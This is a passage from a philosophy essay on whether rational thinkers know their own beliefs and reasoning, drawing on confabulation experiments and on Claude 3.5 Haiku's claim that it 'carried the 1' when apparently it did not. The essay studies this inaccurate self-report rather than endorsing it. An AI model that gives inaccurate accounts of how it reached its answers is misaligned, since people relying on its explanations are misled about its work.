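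This matters because Shoemaker's case for self-knowledge also appeals to correcting mistakes. Fricke (2018) reports in *Reasoning and self-Knowledge* that Shoemaker holds we can't rationally revise our beliefs without knowing that we have them. A notebook can contain both "the total is 95" and "the total is 85" without anyone being at fault. The two sentences are a problem for Ruth only if she believes both. If revising beliefs requires knowing about them, perhaps correcting methods requires knowing about those methods too.

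Explaining ourselves to others can also call for knowledge of how we reached a belief. Winokur discusses a distinction Steven Levine draws. Ruth can defend the claim that 36 and 59 make 95 without mentioning herself, because the evidence is about numbers. But if her friend doubts that she read the price correctly, she has to say something about herself, perhaps that she was standing close to the label and had her glasses on. These are facts about how she came to believe that the tin costs £59.

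Constitutive theorists can reply that knowing one's method is useful but not necessary for rationality. Ruth can do the sum again on paper, and the teacher can guess from the answer 85 that the pupil forgot to carry. Constitutive accounts also imply that someone who deliberately follows a method has some of the knowledge she needs. Shoemaker holds that a rational person can't be self-blind about what she is trying to do, so a pupil who is trying to add in columns knows that she is. She may still forget to carry, and knowing what she was trying to do won't reveal this.

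This reply creates a problem for the argument from cooperation, which may also show only that self-knowledge is useful. Winokur reports Charles Siewert's suggestion that animals might cooperate just as well by behaving in ways that reveal their attitudes, without representing their own minds. Siewert thinks self-knowledge becomes indispensable only when we have to justify our actions to others. Jon Greco agrees that we need it to give our reasons, but thinks it can be as fallible as the rest of our thinking. If usefulness isn't enough to make knowing a method part of having it, then it isn't enough for beliefs either. Constitutive theorists would do better to base the limit on Moore's paradox and the functionalist explanation than on cooperation.

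### Knowing that one has a false belief

Suppose that Claude 3.5 Haiku has beliefs and meets the conditions of the constitutive thesis. Let p be the claim that 36 and 59 make 95, and let c be the claim that the model carried the 1. If the model was sincerely reporting what it had done, it believes both. Self-intimation then gives

B(p), so B(B(p))

B(c), so B(B(c)).

All four of these can be true even if c is false. Authority lets us infer B(c) from B(B(c)), but not c from B(c). That second inference would require the further principle that a rational thinker's beliefs about her own past processes are true, which the constitutive thesis does not include.

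So the thesis implies that the model knows it believes that the answer is 95 and that it carried the 1. Its only mistake is about whether it did carry the 1. People often make this kind of mistake. A woman may be sure that she locked her front door this morning when she left it open. She is wrong about what she did, but she is right that she believes she locked it.

However, the exchange about the sum doesn't confirm the thesis. The model may have been offering a method for getting 95, as a teacher might. If so, it need not believe that it used that method, and asking it would not settle the matter.

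### What the restricted thesis still rules out

If "attitude" meant whatever a rational thinker knows about herself, the restricted thesis would be as empty as Alpha's definition of a polyhedron. It has content only if we can say that someone has a belief without checking whether she knows about it. We can do this for ordinary beliefs. Suppose Ruth brings £95 to the shop, is surprised when the till shows £85, and tells her friend that the total should be £95. We have good evidence that she believes the total should be £95 without asking her about her beliefs.

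According to the thesis, Ruth can't sincerely deny, after thinking about it, that she believes the total is £95 if she isn't confused about the question and still relies on that figure. She can't sincerely say that she believes the total is £85 while having no tendency to treat this as true. Nor can she have ordinary beliefs, a concept of belief and normal intelligence, but not know that any of these beliefs are hers until she learns it in later training.

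The thesis concerns what must be so, so a single coherent case of this kind would refute it, even an imaginary one. Parrott points out that we seem able to imagine someone who believes something without believing that she believes it, whereas we can't imagine something scarlet that isn't red. He doesn't regard this as decisive, because what we seem able to imagine may be impossible. But constitutive theorists have to explain such cases away, which they wouldn't need to do if the thesis were empty.

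Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, argued that we should judge theories against one another, partly by how much each rules out. The rival detection account, on its own, is compatible with a rational thinker who knows her beliefs but not her processes, and with one who knows her processes but not her beliefs. The restricted constitutive thesis rules out the second thinker. This makes it riskier than a detection account in this respect, at least until detection theorists specify which states their mechanism can detect.

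Detection accounts have a different advantage in that they can explain knowledge of beliefs and knowledge of processes in the same way, whereas a constitutive theorist needs a separate explanation for whatever we know about our processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main accounts of self-knowledge already differ in which mental states they try to explain, and some philosophers conclude that we have several ways of knowing ourselves. That makes a limited scope less suspicious, but the constitutive theorist's overall theory is still less simple.

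The rationality and concept conditions threaten the thesis's content more seriously. Whenever someone is wrong about her beliefs, a defender could say that she was irrational at the time, or that she doesn't fully grasp what belief is. If the only evidence for this is the mistake itself, the defender can use the conditions to explain away any failure.

To prevent this, defenders have to say how we can check the conditions independently. We can check Ruth's rationality by watching how she draws conclusions about trains and the weather, and whether she changes her mind when the evidence is against her. We can test her concept of belief by asking where her brother will look for his keys if someone moved them while he was out. Shoemaker's modest standard makes such checks possible, since ordinary people meet it. If Ruth passed every test and was still regularly wrong about her own beliefs, a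 defender who called her irrational would be redefining "rational" to exclude a counterexample, as Delta did with "polyhedron".

The same goes for Shoemaker's limit to "available" beliefs, which depends partly on what a person is ready to assent to. Being ready to assent to "the total is £95" isn't the same as being ready to assent to "I believe that the total is £95". If defenders counted a belief as available only when the person had the second kind of readiness, they would be assuming what they set out to show.

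These conditions are especially tempting to misuse with language models. Suppose that a model used 95 as the sum in a long calculation and then denied believing that the sum was 95. A constitutive theorist could reply that the model isn't a rational thinker, or has no beliefs, and might well be right. But the reply would be more convincing if the theorist had said beforehand what a model must do to qualify as a rational thinker or a believer.

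### Bilgrami's exclusion of dispositions

Restricting the thesis to attitudes leaves out processes, which are not beliefs or desires. Bilgrami also leaves out some beliefs and desires, and part of that second exclusion is harder to defend.

For Bilgrami, a person's dispositions are self-intimating only if they are connected with actions that others could justifiably resent. He also holds that resentment is justified only when the person knows about the dispositions behind the action. An unknown disposition therefore can't meet his condition, so it can't be a counterexample. The person might discover the disposition in psychoanalysis and then be accountable for acting on it, but Bilgrami says in a footnote that this doesn't count, because the disposition would first have to change from unknown to known. His thesis then comes close to the trivial claim that we know about our dispositions as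 long as we know about them.

He can correctly reply that the claim about resentment is substantial and that he argues for it separately. But the claim is hard to accept in the case of the self-deceived person who acts out of spite.

Bilgrami's limit on authority has better support. On his account, the woman who is anxious about her health has contradictory beliefs. One might object that it is uncharitable to attribute these to her. He answers that this is uncharitable only if nothing explains the contradiction, and she may find the thought of illness upsetting or be too busy to face it. This explains how she could have both beliefs, but not why we should think she has both instead of just the belief that she is ill.

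For that, Bilgrami relies on the idea that people can fail to live up to commitments they really have. He has a reason independent of rescuing authority for distinguishing commitments from dispositions. Philosophers describe beliefs both as norms that we can violate and as tendencies to behave in certain ways, and Bilgrami cites Saul Kripke among those who have noticed that the two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

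### Is what remains too trivial?

A principled restriction can still leave a thesis that nobody has much reason to care about. Quassim Cassam makes this kind of objection to much of the philosophy of self-knowledge in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014). Gertler (2016), in *Critical notice of Quassim Cassam, Self-Knowledge for Humans*, identifies two complaints in his objection, one about whose self-knowledge philosophers study and one about what kind.

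Cassam thinks philosophers study an imaginary creature, *homo philosophicus*, whose attitudes are always what they rationally should be. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Self-Knowledge for Humans* compares this creature with *homo economicus*, the supremely rational chooser of classical economics. Cassam (2015) writes that real people "aren't model intellectual citizens", because they reason carelessly and have eccentric beliefs and unrealistic hopes.

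He also thinks that philosophers concentrate on trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks, and neglect "substantial" self-knowledge, which includes knowing your character, your values and what would make you happy. Hilary Kornblith has likewise argued that philosophers expect too much from reflection on our own minds. The exchange about 36 and 59 seems to illustrate the point. The thesis implies at most that the model knows it believes the answer is 95, but people wanted to know how it had added the numbers.

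The complaint about idealisation damages some views more than others. If we learned what we believe by working out what we ought to believe, we would keep getting our irrational beliefs wrong. This may be a problem for Moran, who thinks we can find out whether we believe there will be a war by considering how likely war is. But Shoemaker's thesis doesn't require our beliefs to be reasonable. A man who refuses to fly on Friday the 13th may have no good reason to think the date unlucky, but he still knows that he thinks so. People only have to be rational enough to meet Shoemaker's modest standard. The thesis doesn't apply when they fall below it, for example through exhaustion or panic, so the more often this happens, the less the thesis tells us about actual people.

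The complaint about triviality doesn't show that the restriction is ad hoc, because a claim can be both well supported and unexciting. We also rely on this supposedly trivial self-knowledge more than the complaint implies. Someone who wonders whether she is a coward will consider what she wanted to do on various occasions and how much danger she thought there was. If she had to infer those attitudes from her behaviour, learning about her character would be much harder. Winokur argues that secure knowledge of our own beliefs also makes us better at reasoning with other people. We often start an argument because we think someone disagrees with us, and we can be wrong about that if we are wrong about our own beliefs.

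Still, Cassam's objection limits how the thesis can be used. Suppose a bank manager turns down a loan because she thinks the applicant is a bad risk. If the thesis is true, the applicant can be fairly sure that this is what she thinks. But he probably wants to know how she came to think it, and the thesis gives him no reason to trust what she tells him about that.

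## Human confabulation and the argument that all self-reports are interpretation

The applicant is right to be cautious about the bank manager's explanation, because psychologists have found many situations in which people explain their own judgments wrongly. Constitutive theorists can accept this as long as people are wrong only about how they came to think something, not about what they think. But Peter Carruthers argues that people learn about their attitudes the same fallible way they explain their behaviour, by interpreting themselves. If he is right, nobody has the kind of self-knowledge that the attitude restriction is meant to protect.

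### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* gives the shares as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, from left to right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have made a difference, almost everyone said no.

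In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words that the researchers had chosen to influence a later task. For example, the pair "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when they had to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled how often students gave the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead they said things like "My mother uses Tide" or "I like the Tide box".

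When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these students don't seem to have noticed the effect either. For some of the eight expected answers, nobody reported an influence. For others, many more students reported an influence than had probably been influenced, up to 244% of the estimated number.

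The third experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, the "observers", never saw the file and only guessed how such details would influence them. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

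| Rating | Readers' explanations and observers' guesses | Readers' explanations and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, the readers' explanations bore little relation to the real effects, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on shared theories about what usually influences people. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that no one he hated was there.

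They also propose that a correct explanation shouldn't count as evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Researchers now apply much the same test to language models by asking whether a model can describe itself better than another model can describe it.

### What the experiments leave open

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses. A word pair may have been only part of the cause of an answer. If the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave such an answer after learning the pair would have given it anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" could be the correct explanation. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look foolish. Nisbett and Wilson also picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better at predicting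 what would influence people than the participants were at reporting it.

The preference for the right may not be general. *Right-side Bias* mentions a replication with mixed results and other experiments in which people favoured items in the middle. But the shoppers' explanations are suspect whatever caused their choices. Any woman who said she had chosen a pair for its finer weave was mistaken, since its weave was no finer than the others'. It may still have looked finer to her, and Constantine Sandis has argued that people in such experiments can be right about their reasons while missing a cause of their choice.

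The comparison with observers has problems too. Each correlation in the table rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail, so it tells us little about whether any particular reader knew what had influenced her. The agreement about intelligence is weak evidence of a shared method, because two groups that are both accurate will agree however they reached their answers. Shared mistakes are better evidence, as when two pupils hand in the same wrong answers. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) goes further, arguing that the resemblance to observers can't show a lack of access and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Other critics reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

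Wilson later accepted that the 1977 paper had claimed too much. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), he allowed that people can have privileged access to the causes of responses that the conscious self produces, but have to infer the causes of those that unconscious processes produce. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in their review *Self-Knowledge*, explain that these processes are inaccessible because of how the mind is built, not because people repress them. For example, joggers give higher estimates of a hill's steepness after a long run, but they can still tilt a board to match its slope as accurately as before. The process that guides their hands seems to be separate from the one that produces their stated estimates.

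On Wilson's later view, someone who deliberately adds in columns can know that she carried a 1, but someone to whom 95 simply occurs has to guess how she got it. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more like the second person, since it produced 95 without writing out any steps.

Even in 1977, Nisbett and Wilson thought people know what they are attending to and what sensations they have, and know their own emotions, evaluations and plans at least better than an observer does. This view is close to the attitude restriction, and Nisbett and Wilson were psychologists with no constitutive thesis to defend. The boundary isn't precise, though. Critics complained that they never defined the "processes" to which people supposedly lack access.

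### How people say they do sums

The closest human parallel to the model's mistake comes from children doing arithmetic. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, gave German second graders problems such as 18+5−5. A child can add 5 and then subtract it, or can see that the 5s cancel and answer 18 without calculating. The researchers timed each answer and then asked the child how she got it.

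*From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes how researchers detected a shortcut that a child used but didn't report. If a child answered within four seconds and showed no sign of calculating, but said that she had calculated, the researchers recorded an "unconscious shortcut". Of the 39 children, 31 didn't use the shortcut in the first session and went on to seven more weekly sessions. Almost 90% of these children used it before they first reported it. Their solution times fell suddenly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before their first unconscious shortcut to less than three seconds on the problem where they first used it. Among children who practised only on problems that the shortcut could solve, 80% reported it within five problems of first using it.

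So for a short time, these children, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the right answer and described a familiar method from school, but had apparently used a different one. The evidence is less direct than a trace of the model's circuit, because it depends on four seconds being too short for a seven- or eight-year-old to add and subtract. The sudden drop from 12 seconds makes this plausible.

The children's explanations may also have been partly true. Siegler and Araya built a computer simulation in which the shortcut begins as an interruption of the ordinary calculation and comes earlier with practice. If children work like this, a child who wrongly says that she added and subtracted may at least have started to. The simulation can produce a description of a strategy only when the number of uses multiplied by the average time per use passes a threshold, so at first it cannot describe a new and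 very fast strategy. Since Siegler and Araya designed the simulation to reproduce the children's results, its success is weak evidence that children work this way. But it shows how a process could operate for a while before it began to affect what a child says about it, as we would expect on a detection account. Unlike the language models in earlier experiments, the children also needed no training to describe what they were doing.

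Claude 3.5 Haiku used something like a memorised table to add 6 and 9, but described a procedure. Adults may make the opposite mistake. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, timed 90 adults on all 81 sums of two numbers from 1 to 9. They focused on people who said they remembered the answers to small sums. If these people were right, we might expect 4+3 to take about as long as 2+1. But when both numbers were 4 or less, response times rose steadily with the size of the numbers. In an earlier experiment, the increase was about 20 milliseconds for each unit added to the total. Uittenhove and colleagues conclude that adults count through these sums so quickly that they mistake counting for remembering.

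Other psychologists explain the response times differently. People practise larger sums less often, so they might remember the answers more slowly. Uittenhove and colleagues collected the reports in a separate session after the timed ones, because Kirk and Ashcraft had found in 2001 that asking people to report their strategies can change which strategies they use. This makes the comparison less direct, since someone could have counted in the timed sessions and remembered the answers in the later one.

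People's reports about arithmetic are still often informative. According to *Third graders’ verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, the explanations of 106 Dutch children largely fitted what psychologists know about the speed and errors of different strategies. A constitutive theorist who accepts the attitude restriction can accept all of these findings. The children who used the shortcut without reporting it were wrong about their method, but nothing suggests they were wrong about what they believed the answer to be.

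### Mistakes about attitudes

Other experiments threaten the constitutive thesis more because they concern what people think. Nisbett and Wilson describe one by Bem and McConnell, in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had chosen freely tended to move towards the view in the essay. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students said their opinion had not changed. They were wrong about a past attitude, but the constitutive thesis covers only current attitudes.

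Experiments on "choice blindness" give people much less time to forget. Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give some people the photograph they had rejected. Most of them didn't notice, and many explained why they preferred the face they were now looking at.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) did something similar with moral and political opinions. Participants marked on a paper form how far they agreed with various statements. A trick in the form then reversed the meaning of two statements but left their marks in place. For example, someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email might now appear to have agreed that this should be permitted. When participants reviewed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own opinion,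 and they often argued for it.

Suppose this woman still thinks governments should not monitor email but sincerely says that she thinks they should. She has a false belief about what she believes, which would be a counterexample to authority. Her mistake is about what her opinion is, not how she reached it, so the attitude restriction doesn't exclude this case.

But the experiment doesn't show that this happened. She may have had no settled opinion, or she may have changed her mind while thinking of arguments for the reversed statement. In either case, she could be right about what she thinks now. One way to test this would be to ask her later to sign a petition in favour of monitoring. If she signed it, she would probably believe what she had said.

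She may also have trusted the form, much as Kate trusted her therapist, and a defender of authority could again say that the thesis doesn't cover such beliefs. But that reply raises a problem here, because Kate knew she was taking someone's word for it, while the woman with the form apparently believed she was just giving her opinion. If people can't tell when they are relying on outside evidence about their own opinions, they may do so more often than they realise.

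### Carruthers's argument

Carruthers thinks they always do. His argument has four premises:

1. People sometimes attribute attitudes to themselves that they don't have, because they have misinterpreted their own behaviour and circumstances.
2. When this happens, it seems to them that they are introspecting.
3. The mental system that does the interpreting, which we also use to understand other people, could produce our correct self-reports as well.
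4. Nobody has given a satisfactory account of when a second, more direct way of knowing our attitudes would take over.

Carruthers concludes that all our knowledge of our own beliefs, desires and decisions is interpretation. The system that produces it, which he calls the "mindreading" faculty, works from sensory evidence. It has more evidence about us than other people have, because it can also use our inner speech and mental images.

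In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive…*, Carruthers relies heavily on essay-writing experiments like Bem and McConnell's to support the first premise. For example, students who oppose higher tuition fees might write essays in favour of them. Some sign a statement that they are doing so freely, while others feel they have little choice. Afterwards, only the first group reports less opposition to higher fees, although the two groups' arguments are usually equally good.

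Carruthers rejects the obvious explanation that the first group changed their minds and so reported their opinion truthfully. His evidence comes from cases where the students have several ways to feel better about what they did. If they are first asked how important the issue is, they say that it isn't very important, and then report that they oppose higher fees as much as ever. So writing the essay can't have changed their opinion by itself. Carruthers thinks that the students feel bad because they interpret themselves as having freely done something harmful. When they see the question, they try out possible answers and choose the one that feels right, which is the one that makes the essay seem less harmful. They can't be aware that this answer is false, because knowingly lying would make them feel worse.

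This is a good argument against the idea that the students had changed their minds before they reached the question, but it is less convincing against the idea that they changed their minds in answering it. Carruthers says that a question about one's beliefs could not plausibly produce a new belief in these circumstances. But people often make up their minds when asked what they think, and a student who wants to feel better has a motive to settle on a more comfortable view. On Coliva's account, taking oneself to believe something can even constitute believing it. To tell whether the students changed their minds, we would have to know what they did next, for example whether they still joined protests against higher fees.

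Carruthers also has to explain why we seem to know our own attitudes so directly. He proposes that the mindreading faculty contains two built-in rules. One says that if someone thinks she is in a mental state, she is in it. The other says that if she thinks she is not in it, she is not. In the notation for beliefs, with "¬" for "not", these are

B(B(p)) → B(p)

B(¬B(p)) → ¬B(p).

The first rule is the same as authority. The second implies that someone who believes p doesn't also believe that she doesn't believe p, which is a weak relative of self-intimation. So Carruthers offers a psychological explanation of why the constitutive thesis looks true. For him, the rules are shortcuts that reduce the mindreading faculty's work, and they can be wrong. Because of them, we don't consider other interpretations of our own inner speech, though we sometimes do when someone else says something ambiguous.

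If the rules exist, the fact that first-person authority seems obvious is poor evidence for it. But Shoemaker and Bilgrami also argue for it, and the rules don't show what is wrong with their arguments.

### Two ways of knowing

According to the second premise, confabulation feels like introspection. Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, point out that nobody has systematically asked people whether they think they are introspecting when they confabulate. They also note that people typically sound unsure when they confabulate. One participant who had accepted unusually strong electric shocks began explaining this with "Gee, I don't really know". Another said, "I guess maybe you turned the shock down." People who have acted on a hypnotic suggestion often start by saying that they don't know why they did it. By contrast, most of us can say what we currently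 think without hesitating. Fiala and Nichols take this difference as a sign that different mechanisms are at work, but they admit that their evidence is anecdotal.

Most of their examples are explanations of behaviour. Choice blindness is a harder case for them, because people who argue for an opinion they had just rejected don't seem to lack confidence. Confidence wouldn't help much with a language model either, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement that it had carried the 1 was as unhedged as its answer.

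Some philosophers, such as Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman, accept that we sometimes interpret ourselves but think we also have direct access to some of our thoughts, so they deny that all self-knowledge is interpretation. Carruthers replies that they can't explain when we do which. The experiments with the stockings and the word pairs suggest a simple answer, that we know our attitudes directly and interpret ourselves when someone asks for causes. Carruthers can accept that this fits those experiments, but he objects that people also confabulate about ordinary current attitudes, which on this account they should know directly. His case therefore depends on experiments like those with the essays, where it is hard to tell a false report from a change of mind.

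In a comment on Carruthers's article, another philosopher argues that interpretation alone can't explain how we know our own beliefs. Suppose I hear myself say in inner speech that university fees should not rise. To conclude that I believe this, I need some reason to think that I usually believe what I say to myself. To find that out, I would seem to need another way of knowing my beliefs, so that I could check them against what I say. Carruthers could reply that the mindreading faculty just works on the assumption that they match, and that this assumption gives us knowledge if it is reliable enough. The commentator also makes a simpler point that is harder to answer. Showing that we make mistakes about our own thoughts doesn't show that we make as many as we do about other people's.

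### Can the thesis ignore what produces the report?

Constitutive theorists can instead reply that their thesis is about what it is to have a second-order belief, and leave psychologists to discover how people come to say "I believe that the shop is shut".

Carruthers argues that philosophers of self-knowledge can't defend their view by saying that it is about the person and makes no claims about the underlying processing, as philosophers who think that we see objects directly often do. This is because philosophers of self-knowledge claim that we know our own thoughts in a very different way from how we know other people's. If the mindreading faculty produces both kinds of knowledge, that claim is false.

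The reply partly succeeds. On Shoemaker's functionalist account, the brain state that makes Nadia walk past the shop also makes her say "yes" when a friend asks whether she believes it is shut. That second effect might depend on a mindreading faculty that interprets her inner speech. Shoemaker's account doesn't require the belief to produce her answer directly, so the faculty could be one of the surrounding facts that allow the state to play its role. Nadia's knowledge of her belief would still differ from her friend's knowledge of it, because the friend's interpretation isn't part of what makes Nadia's state a second-order belief.

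But the thesis isn't compatible with every account of how people reach these reports. Suppose the mindreading faculty often failed in intelligent, rational people who had the concept of belief. They would act on beliefs and use them as premises while sincerely denying that they had them. Self-intimation would then be false, and defenders couldn't save it by calling the beliefs "unavailable" just because people denied having them. So constitutive theorists can accept that interpretation produces our reports only if they also hold that a rational thinker's interpretation of her available beliefs doesn't fail in this way. Carruthers thinks it does fail, and he cites the essay experiments as evidence.

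### One network, two sentences

Carruthers's argument seems even stronger for a language model. Suppose we ask Claude 3.5 Haiku what it believes the answer is, and it replies, "I believe it is 95." The same network produced "I carried the 1", so we know without further argument that one system produces both sentences. It learned from human writing both how people explain their sums and how they say what they believe. If "I carried the 1" is only an imitation of what people say, we need a reason to treat "I believe it is 95" as a report of what the model believes.

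The trouble with this argument is that one system can produce two sentences on very different bases. A newsreader may read out the football results and the horoscopes in the same voice, but only the results depend on what happened that day. Similarly, the number in "I believe it is 95" must have a source. If an experimenter made the model answer 98 by suppressing the features for the 6 in 36, we would expect it to say afterwards that it believed the answer was 98. Its claim that it carried the 1 probably doesn't depend in this way on how it added.

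This dependence isn't necessarily introspection. The model may just read its earlier answer in the conversation, which would fit Carruthers's picture, since it would be learning about itself from its own words. Or it may add 36 and 59 again. An experimenter could separate these possibilities with a version of the trick with the form, changing the model's earlier answer from 95 to 85 and then asking what it believes. If the model said 85, it would be relying on the record, as the participants in the choice blindness experiment may have done, and if it said 95, it would be relying on the numbers.

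Neither result would refute a constitutive account. A model that went back to the numbers would be doing what Shoemaker expects of a rational thinker, who answers "Do you believe it is 95?" the same way as "Is it 95?" But if the model says "I believe it is 95" whenever it would have said "It is 95", we may wonder whether "I believe" adds any information about the model.

### Where the "I" comes from

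Two papers from 2026 traced how models come to make claims about themselves. In one of them, *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied small Pythia and OLMo 2 models, whose developers have published versions saved at different stages of training. Šekrst examined about 90,000 text continuations and searched the training data for the phrases the models used. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the text used in the first stage of training, but common in the example dialogues that developers use later to turn a model into an assistant. For OLMo 2, those dialogues contain about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in the first stage.

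The dialogues made it normal for the model to speak as an AI, but the change was shallow. When Šekrst left out the markers that indicate an assistant is speaking, the model mostly returned to its earlier behaviour. Even with its later training, it described a typical human day when asked to write its own diary.

Šekrst sets two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence that the statement is true. The "I" must refer to the model that produced the statement, and the statement must depend on the state it reports. None of the models met both conditions. Šekrst draws the same conclusion about denials of consciousness as about claims to be conscious, since a learned denial is no evidence that the model isn't conscious.

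These conditions help distinguish the two sentences about the sum. "I carried the 1" probably fails the second condition, and it may also fail the first if the "I" is left over from pupils and teachers describing their own sums. "I believe it is 95" does better on the second condition, at least for the number, but it is less clear whether its "I" refers to the model. Šekrst's negative result doesn't settle this, because the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and the tests were about consciousness and the models' descriptions of themselves rather than their beliefs about arithmetic.

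In a study of 206 models, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) compares 67 before and after the later stages of training, using questionnaire items adapted from human psychology. In 62 of the 67, the later training made the model more likely to describe itself as warm, absorbed in things or finding meaning in them. The paper calls this "persona installation". The other process is "attribution gating", in which a model avoids claiming experiences such as distress or loss of control but can still attribute them to people. In an earlier group of 41 models, the quarter that claimed such experiences least gave items about distress an average score of 0.19 out of 1 when answering as themselves, but 0.47 when answering as a typical person.

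The evidence for gating is more mixed than the evidence for persona installation. On average, the later training hardly changed how readily models claimed such experiences. But after it, larger models claimed them less than smaller ones did, whereas size had made no clear difference before.

If these two papers are right, developers can change what a model says about its feelings without finding out whether it has any. They could do the same with beliefs, for example by training a model to answer "The sum is 95, but as an AI I don't have beliefs." That answer is very close to Moore's paradox, but it wouldn't show that the model was self-blind, because the second half might only be a phrase it learned from example dialogues.

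### What is left for the thesis to be about

Carruthers thinks that people have second-order beliefs and that the mindreading faculty produces them. He and constitutive theorists therefore disagree about the same question, whether Nadia's belief that she believes the shop is shut is a further state that she could lack while remaining rational and still treating the shop as shut.

It isn't clear that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a second-order belief to disagree about. The sentence "I believe it is 95" isn't itself such a belief, just as an actor's line isn't a report of what the actor thinks. If a second-order belief has to be a separate representation of the model's own state, nobody has found one behind this sentence, and the sentence alone gives us little reason to expect one. If Shoemaker's functionalism is right, the relevant evidence is instead how the model behaves over many questions. To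 have the belief, it would have to rely on 95 in later calculations, say that it believes the answer is 95 when asked, and withdraw both if it found a mistake. It would also have to do this when the question was worded differently and when nothing in the text cast it as an assistant.

Šekrst's results suggest that small models would do badly on the last of these tests. If a model went on using 95 in its calculations, but only said it believed this when the text cast it as an assistant, its words would be too unstable to express a second-order belief. The model would then probably lack the concept of belief that the constitutive thesis requires, so the thesis wouldn't be false of it. A model that passed all the tests would be harder to classify. Carruthers could say it had become good at interpreting itself, while Shoemaker could say there was nothing more to knowing what it believed.

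## Reasons for belief: between attitudes and mechanisms

When a friend asks Nadia why she thinks the shop is shut, she says it's because the lights are off. She is reporting two beliefs, and also that one rests on the other. Under the attitude restriction, she is guaranteed knowledge of her attitudes but not of the processes behind them, and her reason seems to involve both.

### What "because" adds

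Let p be the claim that the shop is shut, and q the claim that the lights are off. If Nadia says "I believe p because q", she implies that

B(q),

B(p), and

her belief that p rests on her belief that q.

The constitutive thesis says that she knows she has the two beliefs. It says nothing about whether one rests on the other.

Suppose the woman who got the idea that the shop was shut from its shabby sign now notices the dark window as well. She believes that the lights are off, that the shop is shut, and that a dark window is good evidence of a shut shop, so she has all the relevant attitudes that Nadia has. But if the lights came on, Nadia would change her mind and this woman wouldn't, because the sign would still look shabby. They differ in what sustains their belief, and that difference seems to be at least partly causal.

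Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, is among the philosophers who deny that reasons are causes. Since the consideration someone acts on can be false and a genuine explanation can't be, he doubts that the reasons we act for should ever count as the reasons why we act. But he also thinks we can test a stated reason by asking what the person would have done without it. That test is enough to cause difficulty for constitutive accounts, because someone could know everything she believes without knowing what she would have believed if, say, the lights had been on.

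### Knowing why by thinking about the question

Moran says that we can find out whether we believe there will be a war by thinking about war. According to Keeling, Boyle makes a similar claim about reasons, arguing that anyone who reasons "P, so Q" is normally in a position "to know something about why I believe Q". Nadia settled whether the shop was shut by thinking about the lights, and in doing so she came to know the reason for her belief without needing to study herself.

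This fits the agentialist idea that our beliefs are up to us. *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (Strijbos and de Bruin, 2015) quotes Moran's remark that "it is his business what he thinks about something". On this view, a person who states his belief takes responsibility for it, rather than giving evidence about himself as an expert witness would.

Boyle's claim is convincing while someone is making up her mind, but less so for a belief she already has. If the woman who relied on the sign asks herself why she should think the shop is shut, she will see that the dark window is better evidence and mention that, even though it isn't her reason for believing the shop is shut. The problem is easier to see in the version of Boyle's view that Keeling prefers, on which we learn our reasons by considering what reasons there are, because a person can recognise an excellent reason that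 had nothing to do with her belief.

Boyle says only that reasoning "normally" gives us this knowledge, so he can allow exceptions. The question is what a constitutive theorist should say about them.

### The dilemma

Suppose that constitutive theorists extend their thesis to reasons. It would then have two parts, modelled on self-intimation and authority:

If S is rational, has the concept of a reason, and believes p because q, then S believes that she believes p because q.

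If S believes that she believes p because q, then she does believe p because q.

Confabulated reasons are counterexamples to the second part. A shopper who chose the stockings on the right because of their position but sincerely said she preferred them for their weave was wrong about her reason. She was presumably as rational as anyone else, so the rationality condition doesn't exclude her.

If they leave reasons out instead, the thesis may lose its connection with rational control. Suppose Nadia hears about a power cut in the street. The dark window is no longer evidence that the shop is shut, so she ought to reconsider her belief that it is. But if she doesn't know that her belief rests on the lights, she may not see that the power cut is relevant to it. A thinker who knew all her beliefs but none of her reasons would often not know which beliefs to reconsider when she learned something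 new.

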